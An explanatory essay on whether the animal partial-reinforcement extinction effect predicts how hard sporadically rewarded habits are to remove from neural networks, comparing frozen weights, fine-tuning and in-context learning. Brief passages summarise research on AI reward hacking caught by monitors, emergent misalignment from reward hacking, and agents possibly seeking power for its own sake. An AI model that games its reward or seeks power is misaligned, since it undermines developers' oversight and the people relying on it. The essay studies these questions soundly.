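# Whether extinction analogies apply to neural networks with frozen weights or later fine-tuning

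## The argument and the terms it borrows

A neural network trained by reward on many different tasks picks up habits, some of which help in only some of the tasks. One such habit is gathering more information before acting. When a network is learning to repair software, reading the neighbouring files first helps if the fault is in one of them, but wastes time if the fault is a misspelt word on the line it is already looking at. After thousands of training tasks, the finished network may still have the habit, even though it often didn't help. If the developers later want to remove it because the product is slow and customers want typos fixed quickly, it would be useful to know in advance how hard that will be.

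Some people draw on animal psychology to argue that a habit rewarded only now and then across many training tasks may be hard to remove from a neural network. Animals rewarded for only some of their responses often keep responding longer after the rewards stop than animals rewarded every time. The main objection is that neither using a network nor training it further matches what the psychologists did to the animals. Both the argument and the objection depend on terms from the animal laboratory that are easy to misapply.

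### Reward and extinction in animals

Reinforcement is the strengthening of a behaviour by its consequences. When a hungry rat presses a lever and receives a food pellet, it presses more often afterwards. The pellet is the reinforcer or, less formally, the reward. A conditioned reinforcer is a signal, such as the click of the feeder, that comes to strengthen behaviour on its own because food has regularly followed it. Conditioned reinforcers help animals learn from delayed rewards, and *A Threshold-based Scheme for Reinforcement Learning in Neural Networks* (2016) uses them in an artificial network.

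"Extinction" refers to both a procedure and its result. In the procedure, an experimenter withholds a reward that used to follow a behaviour or, in Pavlovian experiments, presents a cue without the food or shock that used to follow it. The result is a decline in responding. A rat can go through hours of the procedure and show little decline, which psychologists call resistance to extinction.

B. F. Skinner, who did much to found this line of research, recalled in his autobiography that he got his first extinction curve by accident. A pellet dispenser jammed while he was out of the room, and the rat kept pressing the lever without getting food. This differs from forgetting, in which a behaviour weakens because the animal hasn't performed it for a while. The rat was still pressing, so it could learn that presses no longer produced food. Nobody punished it or taught it to do something else.

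Partial reinforcement means rewarding a behaviour only some of the times it occurs, such as every fourth lever press, or each press with a probability of one in four. Continuous reinforcement means rewarding it every time. The partial reinforcement extinction effect is the finding that partially reinforced behaviour often outlasts continuously reinforced behaviour once the reward stops. Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell (2024), in *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, call the effect well documented and note that it is a problem for many theories of learning, those in which the likelihood of a response depends on the strength of what the animal has learned. These theories predict that a rat rewarded for every press will have a stronger habit than a rat rewarded for only some of the same number of presses, because it has received more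 pellets, yet it tends to stop pressing sooner.

The effect doesn't always appear. In *No effect of partial reinforcement on fear extinction learning and memory*, Cazares looked for it in the learned fear of a common strain of laboratory mouse and did not find it.

### How a network learns, and when it stops

A neural network's weights are a very large set of adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. A game-playing agent may output a probability for each move. This mapping from inputs to probabilities is the network's policy. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the policy does better by some measure.

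Developers can supply that measure in more than one way. In supervised learning, they give the network demonstrations of the right output. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) contrasts this with reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from reward signals in its environment. The network produces an attempt, a person or a program scores it, and a learning rule adjusts the weights so that well-scored attempts become more likely in similar situations and badly scored ones less likely. The reward is a number used in the learning rule, and the network need not receive it as input, whereas a rat normally perceives its food pellet.

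A large language model usually goes through several stages of training. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) take as their main example a network that developers first pretrain to predict parts of a large dataset, then fine-tune by reinforcement learning on a wide range of computer-based tasks, with a reward function learned from human feedback. Later pipelines have a similar outline. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes one that Anthropic used in a 2025 study, which runs from pretraining through to reinforcement learning on coding tasks. "Fine-tuning" covers any further training of an already trained network, by imitation of examples or by reward.

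In the simplest arrangement, developers freeze the weights when they deploy the model, so the weights don't change during use. Ngo and colleagues assume this clean break between training and deployment, and say they do so for simplicity. A model with frozen weights can still behave differently from one moment to the next because its input changes. If a user types "skip the background reading", the model may well skip it. This in-context adaptation leaves the weights unchanged.

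### The argument, premise by premise

The argument below is a reconstruction. Its first premise comes from writing about AI, its second comes from animal psychology, and the connection between them is an inference.

1. Training on many tasks rewards broadly useful heuristics in many of those tasks, but only some of the time. (A heuristic is a learned tendency to act in a certain way in certain situations, without explicit planning.)
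2. In animals, behaviour that earned a reward only some of the time resists extinction more than behaviour that earned it every time.
3. Networks trained by reward are like animals in the respect that matters here.
4. So broadly useful heuristics will be hard to remove from a network.

The best support for premise 1 comes from shard theory, a proposal about how reward shapes what a learner ends up valuing. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner put it forward in 2022 in "The shard theory of human values". Their example, as retold in *Shard Theory*, an essay on whether the theory is true for humans, is a baby who enjoys juice. The baby learns that grabbing at the pouch, moving around to find it and modelling where it might be all help it get the juice. The last two are ways of gathering information. On this view, human values are "contextually activated heuristics" that develop through experience rather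 than coming ready-made from the genes. Since developers often train AI systems by reinforcement too, the same might be true of AI.

The overview *Shard Theory*, which came out of the SERI MATS research programme, describes the mechanism in more detail, using the example of a baby who gets a lollipop onto its tongue more or less by luck. The sugar triggers a hardwired reward circuit, which reinforces some of the baby's recent computations. The selection is crude, perhaps picking out whatever had been running over the last half-minute and had not been running before. Those computations gain what the overview calls staying power, which means they become more likely to run again when similar inputs appear. If they lead to more lollipops, they gain more of it. A computation that steers behaviour in this way is a shard, and simple shards chain together into larger ones that respond to a wider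 range of situations. Because credit is assigned imprecisely and real situations mix many tasks together, almost anything that regularly helps a little in getting rewards, such as looking before acting, gains some influence over behaviour.

In *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, Turner applies this kind of reasoning to one heuristic, suggesting that AI agents might come to prefer gaining power for its own sake as well as for its usefulness. The readers' comments are closer to premise 1 than his claim is. One reader compares an agent that keeps some savings, or buys a little spare computing power, to a person who takes out insurance or a programmer who adds validation checks to new code. These precautions usually do nothing but occasionally help. Another reader expects an agent to overuse power-seeking because the strategy has succeeded so often. Such frequent success would nearly account for a stubborn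 habit without partial reinforcement.

Shard theory doesn't rest on partial reinforcement either. In the overview, every rewarding event adds staying power, so more reward should mean a firmer habit. This is very close to the kind of theory that, according to Seitz and colleagues, the partial reinforcement extinction effect challenges. The overview also discusses computations that reward strengthens only by accident, such as random jitters that happened to be running when a lollipop arrived. Later events are as likely to weaken these as to strengthen them, and any that survive look more like tics than full-grown values. Shard theory therefore gives reason to expect broadly useful heuristics in a trained network, but doesn't yet show that irregular reward would make them last longer. The overview often uses the term "reinforcement schedules", which can mislead because it means any pairing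 of states of the world with reinforcing events. In animal psychology, a schedule is a rule for which responses earn a reward, and partial and continuous reward are different schedules.

The overview also describes the theory as a research programme whose scientific work has all yet to be done, and says the attempt will probably fail. Premise 1 could still hold if the theory fails, since it needs only the modest claim that training on many tasks strengthens tendencies that help in many of them.

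Premise 3 is harder to support than it looks, although animals and networks resemble each other in many general ways. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* describes a likely counterpart in the brain to temporal difference learning, a classic learning algorithm. It also describes parallels in behaviour and neural activity for newer algorithms that train deep networks. Extinction itself can occur in an artificial network, as in *A Threshold-based Scheme for Reinforcement Learning in Neural Networks*, where an agent's behaviours weaken and finally become random when the reward stops. One commenter on *An ML interpretation of shard theory* joked that people in this area are reinventing behaviourism (the school that explains behaviour by its history of reward and punishment), only this time they are programming agents for which it is true. Someone replied that behaviourism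 is wrong and that shard theory differs from it in important ways.

None of this settles premise 3, which requires networks to share whatever makes partially rewarded animals persist. If, for instance, these animals persist because they are used to long gaps between rewards and so are slow to notice that the rewards have stopped, a network would need some counterpart of noticing. A network could learn from reward, and even show extinction, without that counterpart.

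### Three things "sporadically rewarded" can mean

People who say that training rewards a heuristic "sporadically" may mean any of three things. The invented figures below illustrate the differences for a training run of 100,000 task attempts.

| What "sporadic" means | Times the habit occurs | Times reward follows it | Kinds of task involved | Partial reinforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded on a fraction of occurrences | 10,000 | 3,000 | 1 | Yes |
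| Rarely encountered | 50 | 50 | 1 | No |
| Rewarded in many different contexts | 10,000 | 10,000 | 40 | No |

Only the habit in the top row resembles that of a rat on partial reinforcement. The habit in the middle row is seldom needed but is rewarded every time it is used. For example, a network might learn to look for a warning label in a type of document that turns up once in two thousand tasks, and earn a reward each time. The habit might be weak because it earned only fifty rewards, or it might survive because later training seldom touches it. Experiments on partial reinforcement don't test either possibility. The habit in the bottom row is rewarded every time, across forty kinds of task. Its breadth could make it hard to remove for a reason unrelated to partial reward, since developers who train it away in one kind of task may leave it intact in the other thirty-nine.

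A real habit can be a mixture. Reading the surrounding files before an edit might come up in forty kinds of task, be rewarded unpredictably in ten of them, and almost never arise in five others. Premise 2 then applies to the ten where the reward is unpredictable.

Even there the figures can mislead, because a habit can be rewarded irregularly overall while the reward is predictable on each occasion. Psychologists call a signal that a reward is available a discriminative stimulus. If a pigeon gets food for every peck under a green light and none under a red light, it learns to peck under the green. A tally of its early pecks would show that only about half were rewarded, but the pigeon is on continuous reinforcement under one light and on extinction under the other. A network that can read a bug report may be in the same position. If extra reading is always rewarded when the report mentions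 several files and never when it mentions a typo, the network can learn to do the extra reading only in the first case. Premise 1 connects with premise 2 only if, among occasions that look alike to the network, some are rewarded and some are not.

It is also easy to confuse how often a habit helps with how often a reward follows it. Suppose the developers reward a network whenever the repaired software passes its tests. On an easy repair, the network reads five files it doesn't need, fixes the typo, passes the tests and collects the full reward. If the network passes the tests on 95 percent of the tasks in which it reads first, then reward follows the reading 95 percent of the time, even if the reading made a difference in only one task out of ten. The habit is then rewarded almost continuously although it helps only sporadically. The reward rate is the one to compare with the animal experiments,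 because those experiments vary reward. This changes if the developers also penalize the network for time or for the amount of text it reads, since unnecessary reading then lowers the score.

### The objection

The objection has two halves, one about models in use and one about models in further training.

A deployed model with frozen weights does not undergo extinction. Withholding food changes a rat's behavior because the rat keeps learning when the food doesn't come, but no learning rule is running in the deployed model. Its habit of reading first can fail to help a million customers in a row without changing the weights. On this view, a habit that persists in deployment is not evidence of resistance to extinction, because the model never went through the extinction procedure.

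An experiment by Langosco and others, described by Ngo and colleagues, shows how easily a frozen policy could be mistaken for a stubborn habit. An agent earned rewards for opening boxes, and each box took one key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. During testing there were more keys than boxes, and the agent kept collecting keys long after it had any use for them. An onlooker might call that a stubborn habit. But if nothing was updating the policy during the test, the agent could not have dropped the habit, however weak it was.

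Fine-tuning does change the weights, and the second half of the objection concerns what it changes them towards. Skinner's jammed dispenser only withheld reward, but developers who want a network to stop reading before every edit do more than that. They may train it to imitate examples of typos fixed straight away, or let it try and score the quick repairs above the slow ones. *Steering RL Training* compares other interventions of this kind, aimed at reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is given. Two of them are penalising the attempts that a monitor flags and screening those attempts out. The penalties did more than screening to prevent the hacking, but with less accurate monitors they also did more damage to the models' coding performance.

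These methods resemble two other animal training techniques more than they resemble extinction. One is counterconditioning, which pairs an old cue with an outcome of the opposite value. The other is rewarding a different response in the old situation while the old response earns nothing. The partial reinforcement extinction effect describes what animals do when a reward stops. According to the objection, it does not predict what a network will do when someone trains a replacement behaviour.

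## Why animals persist after partial reinforcement

Psychologists have been testing premise 2 since 1939, when Lloyd Humphreys reported the partial reinforcement extinction effect in people. Many later experiments have found the effect in rats, pigeons and humans, but some careful ones haven't. Psychologists still disagree about what causes the effect, and premise 3 depends on the answer because a network would have to share that cause.

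### The two-phase experiment

*Affective–associative two-process theory* (Lowe, Almér and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual experiment as an acquisition phase, in which animals earn rewards for responding to a cue, followed by extinction.

In one of the older studies they discuss, by Kruse and Overmier, a rat heard either a clicker or a tone. Three seconds later it got access to two levers, one correct after the clicker and the other after the tone. Ten correct presses in a row earned food every time after one sound, but only half the time after the other. When the food stopped altogether, the rats kept up the response that had earned food half the time for longer than the other response.

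Each of these rats experienced both schedules. Other experimenters put a separate group of animals on each schedule, and Lowe and colleagues report that the effect appears most consistently in that design. The choice of design also matters for the theories.

### Frustration and memory

Abram Amsel attributed persistence after partial reinforcement to frustration. In his account, as Seitz and colleagues describe it, a rat that has come to expect food becomes frustrated when it gets none, and the frustration lasts into the next trial. If that trial ends in food, the rat starts to associate frustration with getting food. After enough of these sequences, frustration itself prompts the rat to respond. When the food stops for good, every trial is frustrating, so the partially rewarded rat keeps pressing. A rat that always got food was never frustrated during training, so it never learned to press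 when frustrated.

For this to work, a rat must expect rewards and react when one fails to arrive. The reaction must last beyond the trial, and the rat must be able to associate it with reward.

E. J. Capaldi's sequential theory is similar, but with memory in place of frustration. After an unrewarded trial, the rat starts the next one remembering that it got no food. If that next trial ends in food, the memory becomes a cue for responding. In extinction, the rat has this memory on every trial, so it keeps responding. A continuously rewarded rat has learned to respond only when it remembers getting food.

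Under Capaldi's theory, the order of the trials should matter, because an unrewarded trial increases persistence only if a rewarded one follows it. Ten rewarded trials followed by ten unrewarded ones should produce less persistence than the same twenty trials mixed together. Cazares cites some support for the idea that order matters, from work by Harris in which rats that had long runs of unrewarded trials were more resistant to extinction.

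If persistence depends on remembering failures, it should also weaken when those memories become harder to recall. Norton and Harris (2022), in *Delaying extinction weakens the partial reinforcement extinction effect*, tested this in rats by using a cue that signalled food and recording the rats' activity at the food tray. The partial reinforcement extinction effect shrank significantly when they left a long gap between training and extinction. They interpret this to mean that time makes it harder for rats to retrieve memories of non-reward, including those formed during training. The result is hard to explain if partial reward simply builds a stronger habit, since a stronger habit should survive the wait at least as well as a weaker one.

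An experiment that Robert Rescorla published in 1999 is hard to explain with either Amsel's or Capaldi's theory. He trained pigeons on some cues that always led to a reward and others that only sometimes did, and he mixed the two within a session. A pigeon would therefore often meet an always-rewarded cue just after going unrewarded on a different cue. The leftover frustration in Amsel's theory, or the memory of the missed reward in Capaldi's, should have made the pigeon persist with both kinds of cue. But the pigeons still gave up sooner on the cues that had always led to a reward. According to Seitz and colleagues, other researchers have since found the same thing several times in rats.

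Seitz and colleagues have their own explanation, which doesn't need anything to carry over from one trial to the next. They suppose that a pigeon forms two associations between a cue and pecking. The excitatory one grows when a peck brings food, and the inhibitory one grows when a peck brings nothing. The pigeon's tendency to peck depends on the difference between them, together with competition from other things it could be doing. After each unrewarded peck, the inhibitory association changes by this rule, on a scale from 0 to 1:

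new strength = old strength + learning rate × (1 − old strength)

This example uses a learning rate of 0.1, which is much larger than theirs but makes the sums easy. If a cue has always led to food, its inhibitory strength starts at 0 and rises to 0.1 after the first failure. If a cue has often failed, its inhibitory strength might already be 0.6, and one more failure raises it only to 0.64. Extinction therefore teaches the pigeon much more about the first cue than about the second.

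To test this, they trained four pigeons for twelve daily sessions to peck a white key on a screen below a coloured rectangle. With two of the colours, pecking produced food on every trial. With the other two, it produced food on about a quarter of the trials, but for one of these the key disappeared on trials without food. The pigeons couldn't make unrewarded pecks when the key was missing, so they had little chance to build up inhibition. Amsel's and Capaldi's theories still predict persistence for that colour, because the pigeons repeatedly saw it without getting food. But pecking for that colour declined about as fast as for a continuously rewarded one, while pecking for the ordinary partially rewarded colour lasted longer.

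The test is clever, but it used only four pigeons, and the measurements are hard to interpret. Seitz and colleagues expressed pecking at each colour as a proportion of the pecking it received on the first day of extinction. On that day the pigeons pecked unusually fast at the two colours for which pecking later declined quickly, so part of the decline was just the end of a burst. They acknowledge that the burst was largely responsible for the effect they saw. They also point out that their model, if trained long enough on partial reward, would eventually stop pecking altogether, which real animals don't seem to do.

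### Counting the missed rewards

C. R. Gallistel and John Gibbon suggested that animals keep track of how many expected rewards have failed to arrive. Suppose a rat quits after missing ten expected pellets. If every press used to produce a pellet, the rat quits after ten unrewarded presses. If only one press in four did, a rat with the same limit quits after forty. The second rat persists longer because its missed pellets add up more slowly, even though it tolerates the same number of them.

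On this account, the animal needs to estimate how often rewards usually come and keep track of what it has missed since the last one, but it doesn't need to react emotionally to failure.

Experimenters can test the idea by varying the chance of reward on each trial while keeping the rate of reward over time the same. Suppose one sound lasts ten seconds on average and ends in food half the time, while another lasts twenty seconds and always ends in food. Both sounds give the animal an average of one pellet per twenty seconds of sound. If animals compare missing food with the rate over time, they should stop responding to both sounds after hearing them for the same total time without food.

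Rats don't seem to do that. Chan and Harris matched the rates in this way and still found that responding to the partially rewarded cue lasted longer. Sanderson, Austen and colleagues (2025) cite a series of rat studies that agree in *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*. The counting idea could still hold if animals count trials instead of seconds. Harris has argued that an animal can be sure no food is coming only when the cue ends. Each trial then gives it one piece of evidence, however long the trial lasts, and it needs more trials without food to tell that the food has stopped if the cue used to be rewarded only half the time.

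Sanderson and colleagues made the same comparison in mice and got a different result. In the first experiment, separate groups of mice learned about a half-rewarded or an always-rewarded sound, with the rates matched. In the second, sixteen mice each learned about both kinds of cue. When the food stopped, responses to the cues declined at about the same speed under both schedules. The statistical support for no difference was modest, at a little over two to one in the first experiment and three to one in the second.

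The mice had nevertheless learned which cues were reliable. When a cue ended without food, they went to the food tray more often if food had always followed that cue before. But they didn't stop responding to that cue any sooner.

Mice do show the partial reinforcement extinction effect in some other experiments that didn't match the rates, such as running down an alley for food. A 2024 mouse study by Mallea and others reported the effect with the rates matched. Sanderson and colleagues aren't convinced, because the continuously rewarded mice were responding more when extinction began and never responded less than the partially rewarded ones. If their own result holds up, Gallistel and Gibbon's account may be roughly right for mice in this kind of experiment and wrong for rats. Sanderson and colleagues say they don't know why the two species should differ.

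### Failing to notice that the rules have changed

A pigeon that has always got food for pecking encounters something new the first time no food comes. When food comes on a random quarter of trials, any given five trials will all pass without food about 24 percent of the time, and any given ten about 6 percent of the time, so even ten trials in a row without food are only weak evidence that anything has changed.

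To explain how animals detect a change, Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013) propose in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* that animals sort their experiences into situations, each with its own hidden cause. An animal adjusts its memory of the current situation when events are close to what it expected. If the gap is large and persistent, it infers that it is in a new situation and forms a new memory, leaving the old one intact. Ordinary extinction is an abrupt change, so the animal soon learns that there is a "food" situation and a "no food" situation. Partial reward makes the two look alike, so the animal keeps behaving as if nothing had changed.

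Redish and colleagues had earlier developed a related idea in a reinforcement learning model, which classified the situations it encountered as "states". When rewards kept falling short of its predictions, the model could split one state into two and learn separately about each. Gershman and colleagues report that a learner of this kind shows the partial reinforcement extinction effect when it uses the time since its last reward to tell the states apart. So the effect isn't confined to living things. But this learner could use its recent history of reward to decide which situation it was in, and not every artificial learner can do that.

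Gershman and colleagues tested the more general idea, that abrupt changes create new memories, in rats that had learned to fear a tone paired with a shock. The next day the rats heard the tone 24 more times. One group got no shocks, a second got five spaced further apart each time, and a third got five spaced closer together each time. The last nine tones came without a shock for all three groups, and by the end they froze (stayed still out of fear) a similar amount.

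A month later, the rats that had received no shocks froze for 28 percent of the tone, compared with 22 percent for those whose shocks had gradually become less frequent and 34 percent for those whose shocks had become more frequent. A second experiment used the same training, then gave the rats two unannounced shocks the next day before testing them again. This time the three groups froze for 54, 32 and 56 percent of the tone, respectively, a wider gap between the gradual group and the other two. The two groups that received shocks had the same number of them, so the number can't explain why fear returned less in the gradual group. The result fits the idea that a gradual change leads an animal to revise its old memory, whereas a sudden change leads it to form a new memory alongside the old one.

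Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that this is a different matter from persistence after partial reward, but they draw a prediction from it. If partial reward makes training and extinction seem like one situation, extinguished behaviour should be less likely to return later. Cazares found no sign of this in mice, whose fear was higher thirty days after extinction than two days after it, whether the shocks had followed every tone or only half of them. But those mice hadn't shown the partial reinforcement extinction effect either, so the result is only weak evidence against the theory.

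### How reliable the effect is

The partial reinforcement effect is well supported in experiments where animals work for food, but the evidence is weaker elsewhere. Hilton (1967) observed in a doctoral thesis that most of the animal evidence came from experiments where the animal had to earn its reward. The few researchers who had tried Pavlovian conditioning with animals, where the reward or shock comes whatever the animal does, had found it extremely difficult to get a substantial or reliable effect.

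In recent fear experiments, Cazares gave mice three shocks a day for two days. One group heard a tone just before each shock and at no other time, while the other group also heard three tones a day without a shock. Both groups then heard twelve tones a day for three days without shocks, and they lost their fear at the same pace.

Cazares then varied the procedure to try to bring out the effect. The experiments used longer tones, more shocks, weaker shocks, a single day of training, and a schedule in which only one tone in ten led to a shock. One added a block of twenty tones without shocks between the two days of training. None of these changes made partially trained mice more persistent. In the weak-shock experiment, there was a hint of the opposite on the second day of extinction, when fear fell faster in mice that had been shocked after half of the tones than in mice that had been shocked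 after every tone.

Other fear experiments consistently find the effect in people, and in rats when the measure is how much a frightening signal reduces lever pressing for food. Cazares suggests that the mice's training trials may have been too close together, since studies with one trial per session over many sessions have found clearer evidence. Even so, the effect can disappear when the procedure looks suitable and the schedule is partial, which is a problem for the argument about neural networks.

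The effect sometimes reverses. Lowe and colleagues discuss an experiment by Svartdal in which people saw two-button sequences on a screen and had to work out that the right answer was to press the opposite sequence. The screen was red on some trials and green on others. People were always told when they were correct with one colour, but only sometimes with the other. When the feedback stopped, they abandoned the rule sooner for the colour with less feedback. When Svartdal put separate groups on the two schedules, he found the usual effect, with the partial-feedback group persisting longer.

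Lowe and colleagues built a model that reproduces both Svartdal's reversal and the rat result from Kruse and Overmier. In the model, a learner comes to expect missing rewards, and that expectation helps it choose what to do. The rats had a separate lever for each sound, so the expectation could become tied to a particular response. Svartdal's subjects had to use the same response for both colours, which in the model removes the advantage of partial reward. Other theories also address the conflicting results, including behavioural momentum theory, which links persistence to how much reward an animal has received in a situation.

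Partial reward can be a bad way to establish a habit, even where it makes behaviour more persistent. Hochman and Erev (2013), in *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, set out to explain why laboratory studies show advantages for partial reward that field studies have failed to find. They had people choose between options and rewarded one option either every time or only some of the time. Partial reward made people choose that option more once the rewards stopped. But it also made them choose it less during training, and this loss was much larger than the later gain.

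A second experiment varied how attractive the alternative was. Across training and extinction combined, partial reward made people choose the promoted option less often when the alternative was relatively good and more often when the alternative was relatively poor. The extinction phase alone does not show this. An occasionally rewarded habit may fade slowly once learned, but a learner with a better alternative may hardly adopt it in the first place.

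Hochman and Erev could account for their results by assuming that people choose whatever worked best in similar circumstances before. This assumption fit best when "similar" meant that the last four outcomes were the same. Someone who has just failed four times in a row would then recall what followed earlier runs of four failures. If rewards came at random on half of the training trials, about one in sixteen sets of four consecutive trials would have been all failures, and half of those would have been followed by a reward. Someone who was always rewarded in training has no such memories. This explanation is close to Capaldi's theory, except that the person compares sequences of outcomes and not just the last one.

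### Why persistence might be useful

Anselme and Güntürkün (2026), in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, argue that persisting after rewards have stopped for good looks foolish only because of the laboratory. In a conditioning chamber with one lever and no food, persistence achieves nothing. In the wild, most animals often fail to get food but still have to eat, so a leopard that gave up hunting after a few failures would starve. Anselme and Güntürkün cite hunting success rates of 47 percent for peregrine falcons, 30 percent for spotted hyenas and 14 to 38 percent for leopards.

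They also point out that animals tend to spend more time looking for food when it is scarce, and that foragers facing unpredictable rewards stay in poor patches longer than they should. On their view, evolution has favoured animals that respond to a loss of reward by trying harder, trying something else or coming back later.

This is plausible, but it mainly addresses why animals would have evolved to persist, not the mechanism. Anselme and Güntürkün mention two possible mechanisms. Animals may learn during training to tolerate going without a reward. Or partially rewarded animals may be less surprised when extinction begins, and so pay less attention to their surroundings and stay focused on the task.

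They expect similar evolutionary pressures to shape extinction whether the animal is seeking food or avoiding harm. Cazares suggests a narrower reading. Freezing is a defence against predators that has to work immediately, so it may depend less on the reinforcement schedule than searching for food does. The mouse results support this narrower reading, but the human fear experiments don't. Either way, if evolution gave animals this persistence because food is unpredictable, it is risky to assume that anything that learns from reward will have it too.

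### What the explanations have in common

All of these explanations require the learner to register non-reward. A missing pellet has to affect the rat, which usually means that the rat was expecting one. The learner also has to retain something from that experience, though the explanations differ on what. It might be frustration that lasts into the next trial, a memory of the last few outcomes, an inhibitory association, or an estimate of how often a situation leads to reward. Whatever the learner retains then has to affect its behavior when the rewards stop.

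Sanderson and colleagues' results in mice suggest that this last step can fail. The mice checked the food tray less often after the less reliable cues ended, so they had learned the difference in reliability and remembered it. Yet this made no detectable difference to how long they kept responding to the cues themselves.

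## What happens to a habit when the weights are frozen

A rat eventually gives up because each missing pellet changes something in the rat. A thought experiment by the essayist Gwern Branwen illustrates when a missing reward changes a network and when it doesn't.

### The two-armed bandit

A two-armed bandit is a gambling machine with two levers, or arms, that may pay out at different rates. In Gwern's version, the left arm earns a reward of 1 and the right arm earns nothing. A developer trains a very simple network that takes no input and outputs only a choice between left and right. Reward raises the probability of choosing left until the network does so nearly every time, and then the developer ends the training.

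Now the payoffs swap. The network would keep picking left for a million pulls, although left earns nothing and right would earn 1 every time. It receives no input about rewards, and the learning rule that used to turn rewards into weight changes is no longer running.

In Gwern's example, the left arm always gave a reward during training. Suppose instead that it had rewarded a random quarter of pulls, and that the resulting network chose left 97 percent of the time when training ended, compared with 99 percent for the original. Neither figure changes after the swap. Because neither habit fades, neither can outlast the other, so these networks can't show a partial reinforcement extinction effect.

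The extinction procedure can therefore take place in deployment, but the learning process that makes it work on a rat can't.

Deployment puts almost every habit through the extinction procedure at once. In ordinary use, no score reaches a learning rule, so the reward stops for reading the neighbouring files, but also for writing correct code and answering in the user's own language. Because the weights are frozen, the model keeps all these habits, whether or not they are useful. If the weights responded to the missing reward as a rat responds to an empty feeder, the model would start losing its skills on the day of its release.

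The explanation from animal psychology doesn't apply to a deployed model with frozen weights, but habits from training can still outlive their usefulness, for the simpler reason that the weights don't change. If a company releases a coding model that reads five files before fixing a typo, the model will keep reading five files no matter how long the company waits.

But that reason applies to all habits, so it gives no grounds for singling out the sporadically rewarded ones. The company also can't use it to judge how hard the habit would be to train away. While the weights are frozen, a habit that ten more training steps would remove looks the same as one that would survive ten thousand.

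### A network that can see its rewards

Gwern's second network is recurrent, meaning it carries an internal state from one step to the next. The developer also feeds it the history of its own rewards. After a swap, it picks the wrong arm a few times, perhaps five, and then abruptly changes to the right one. Only its internal state differs after the change, since its weights stay the same throughout.

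In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) showed how ordinary training can produce a network like this. They trained a recurrent network on 20,000 episodes, each consisting of 100 pulls on a new two-armed bandit with its own payoff probabilities. At every step the network received its previous choice, the reward that followed and the trial number.

A policy can do well across thousands of different bandits by trying the arms, keeping a record of their rewards and favouring the better one, but not by always preferring the same arm. Training therefore favoured weights that made the internal state act as such a record. In effect, a slow learning rule that changes the weights had produced a faster way of learning that doesn't need to change them.

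Wang and colleagues then froze the weights by setting the learning rate to zero, and tested the network on 300 new episodes. It still learned which arm was better within each episode. It outperformed two standard hand-designed methods for such problems, but not the theoretically optimal method. When they removed the reward from the network's inputs, its performance fell to chance. Without reward as an input, the network is in the same position as Gwern's first one.

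In another of their experiments, the payoffs changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. The network's only information about which kind of episode it was in came from its sequence of rewards, yet it adjusted faster when the payoffs were changing quickly. How soon it abandoned an arm depended on how much the payoffs had been changing recently, much as in theories where animals infer that their situation has changed.

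*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) compared trained recurrent networks with players that use probability theory perfectly. The two behaved almost identically on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, and their internal states matched closely enough that each could approximately stand in for the other. In one of the bandit tasks, a perfect player only has to remember how many times each arm has produced a reward and how many times it hasn't, so the result suggests that the networks had learned to keep something like those counts.

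*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), an earlier theoretical paper, predicted this. It argues that training on many sampled tasks approximates averaging over the tasks the learner might be facing, so the best-scoring policy is one that correctly updates its hypotheses about which task it faces. Mikulik and colleagues tested small networks on episodes of only 20 steps, using problems chosen because the perfect answer was known, so it would be a stretch to assume that a large language model repairing software performs the same calculation.

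Animals seem to use both kinds of learning. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* describes work by Hattori and others on a task in which the rewarded choice kept reversing. To improve from one session to the next, the animals relied on changes to the connections between neurons in a region at the front of the brain. To adjust within a session, they relied on changes in that region's activity. A frozen network can adjust in a similar way through changes in its activity, but its connections stay fixed.

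### Counting the missing rewards

A network that tracks its rewards could show a partial reinforcement effect without any change to its weights. Suppose each action has earned a reward with probability *p*, and then the rewards stop. The network has two hypotheses to compare: the reward is still on and the missing rewards are due to chance, or the reward has been switched off.

If the reward is off, a failure is certain. If it is still on, a failure has probability 1 − *p*. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "off" by 1/(1 − *p*). If those odds start at 1 to 99, then after *n* failures in a row they are:

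odds of "off" to "on" = (1/99) × (1/(1 − *p*))ⁿ

"Off" becomes the more likely hypothesis when this number exceeds 1. If the reward had come 90 percent of the time, each failure multiplies the odds by 10, so two failures are enough. At 50 percent, each failure only doubles the odds, so it takes seven. At 25 percent, it takes sixteen. The table also shows the result for a network that starts with odds of 1 to 9 because its training led it to assign a higher probability to rewards stopping.

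| How often the reward used to come | Each failure multiplies the odds by | Failures needed, starting at 1 to 99 | Failures needed, starting at 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 25% | 1.33 | 16 | 8 |

If the reward had come every single time, and the network took that as a rule without exceptions, one failure would settle the matter.

This resembles the idea that animals count missed rewards, but it gives a different answer. A network that used to earn a reward 25 percent of the time has missed four expected rewards after sixteen failures, while one that earned a reward 90 percent of the time has missed only 1.8 after two failures. The network that was rewarded less often persists for more attempts and misses more expected rewards before it stops.

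The effect depends on what the network learned during training. The bandits that Mikulik and colleagues used kept the same reward probabilities throughout an episode, so a network trained on them would not learn that rewards can stop. It would average its results. Suppose one arm has given a reward on all 100 of its pulls and another on 25 of 100, and the alternative in each case is an arm known to give a reward 20 percent of the time. When the rewards stop, the first average takes more than 400 failures to fall below 20 percent, while the second takes just over 25, which is the reverse of the partial reinforcement effect. In-context adaptation can therefore make an occasionally rewarded habit more or less persistent, and the partial reinforcement effect appears only if the network has learned in training that rewards sometimes stop for good.

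The calculation uses the reward rate so far in the network's current episode or conversation. The original argument, however, was about habits that earned rewards sporadically during training, perhaps months earlier, and a new conversation contains no record of those rewards.

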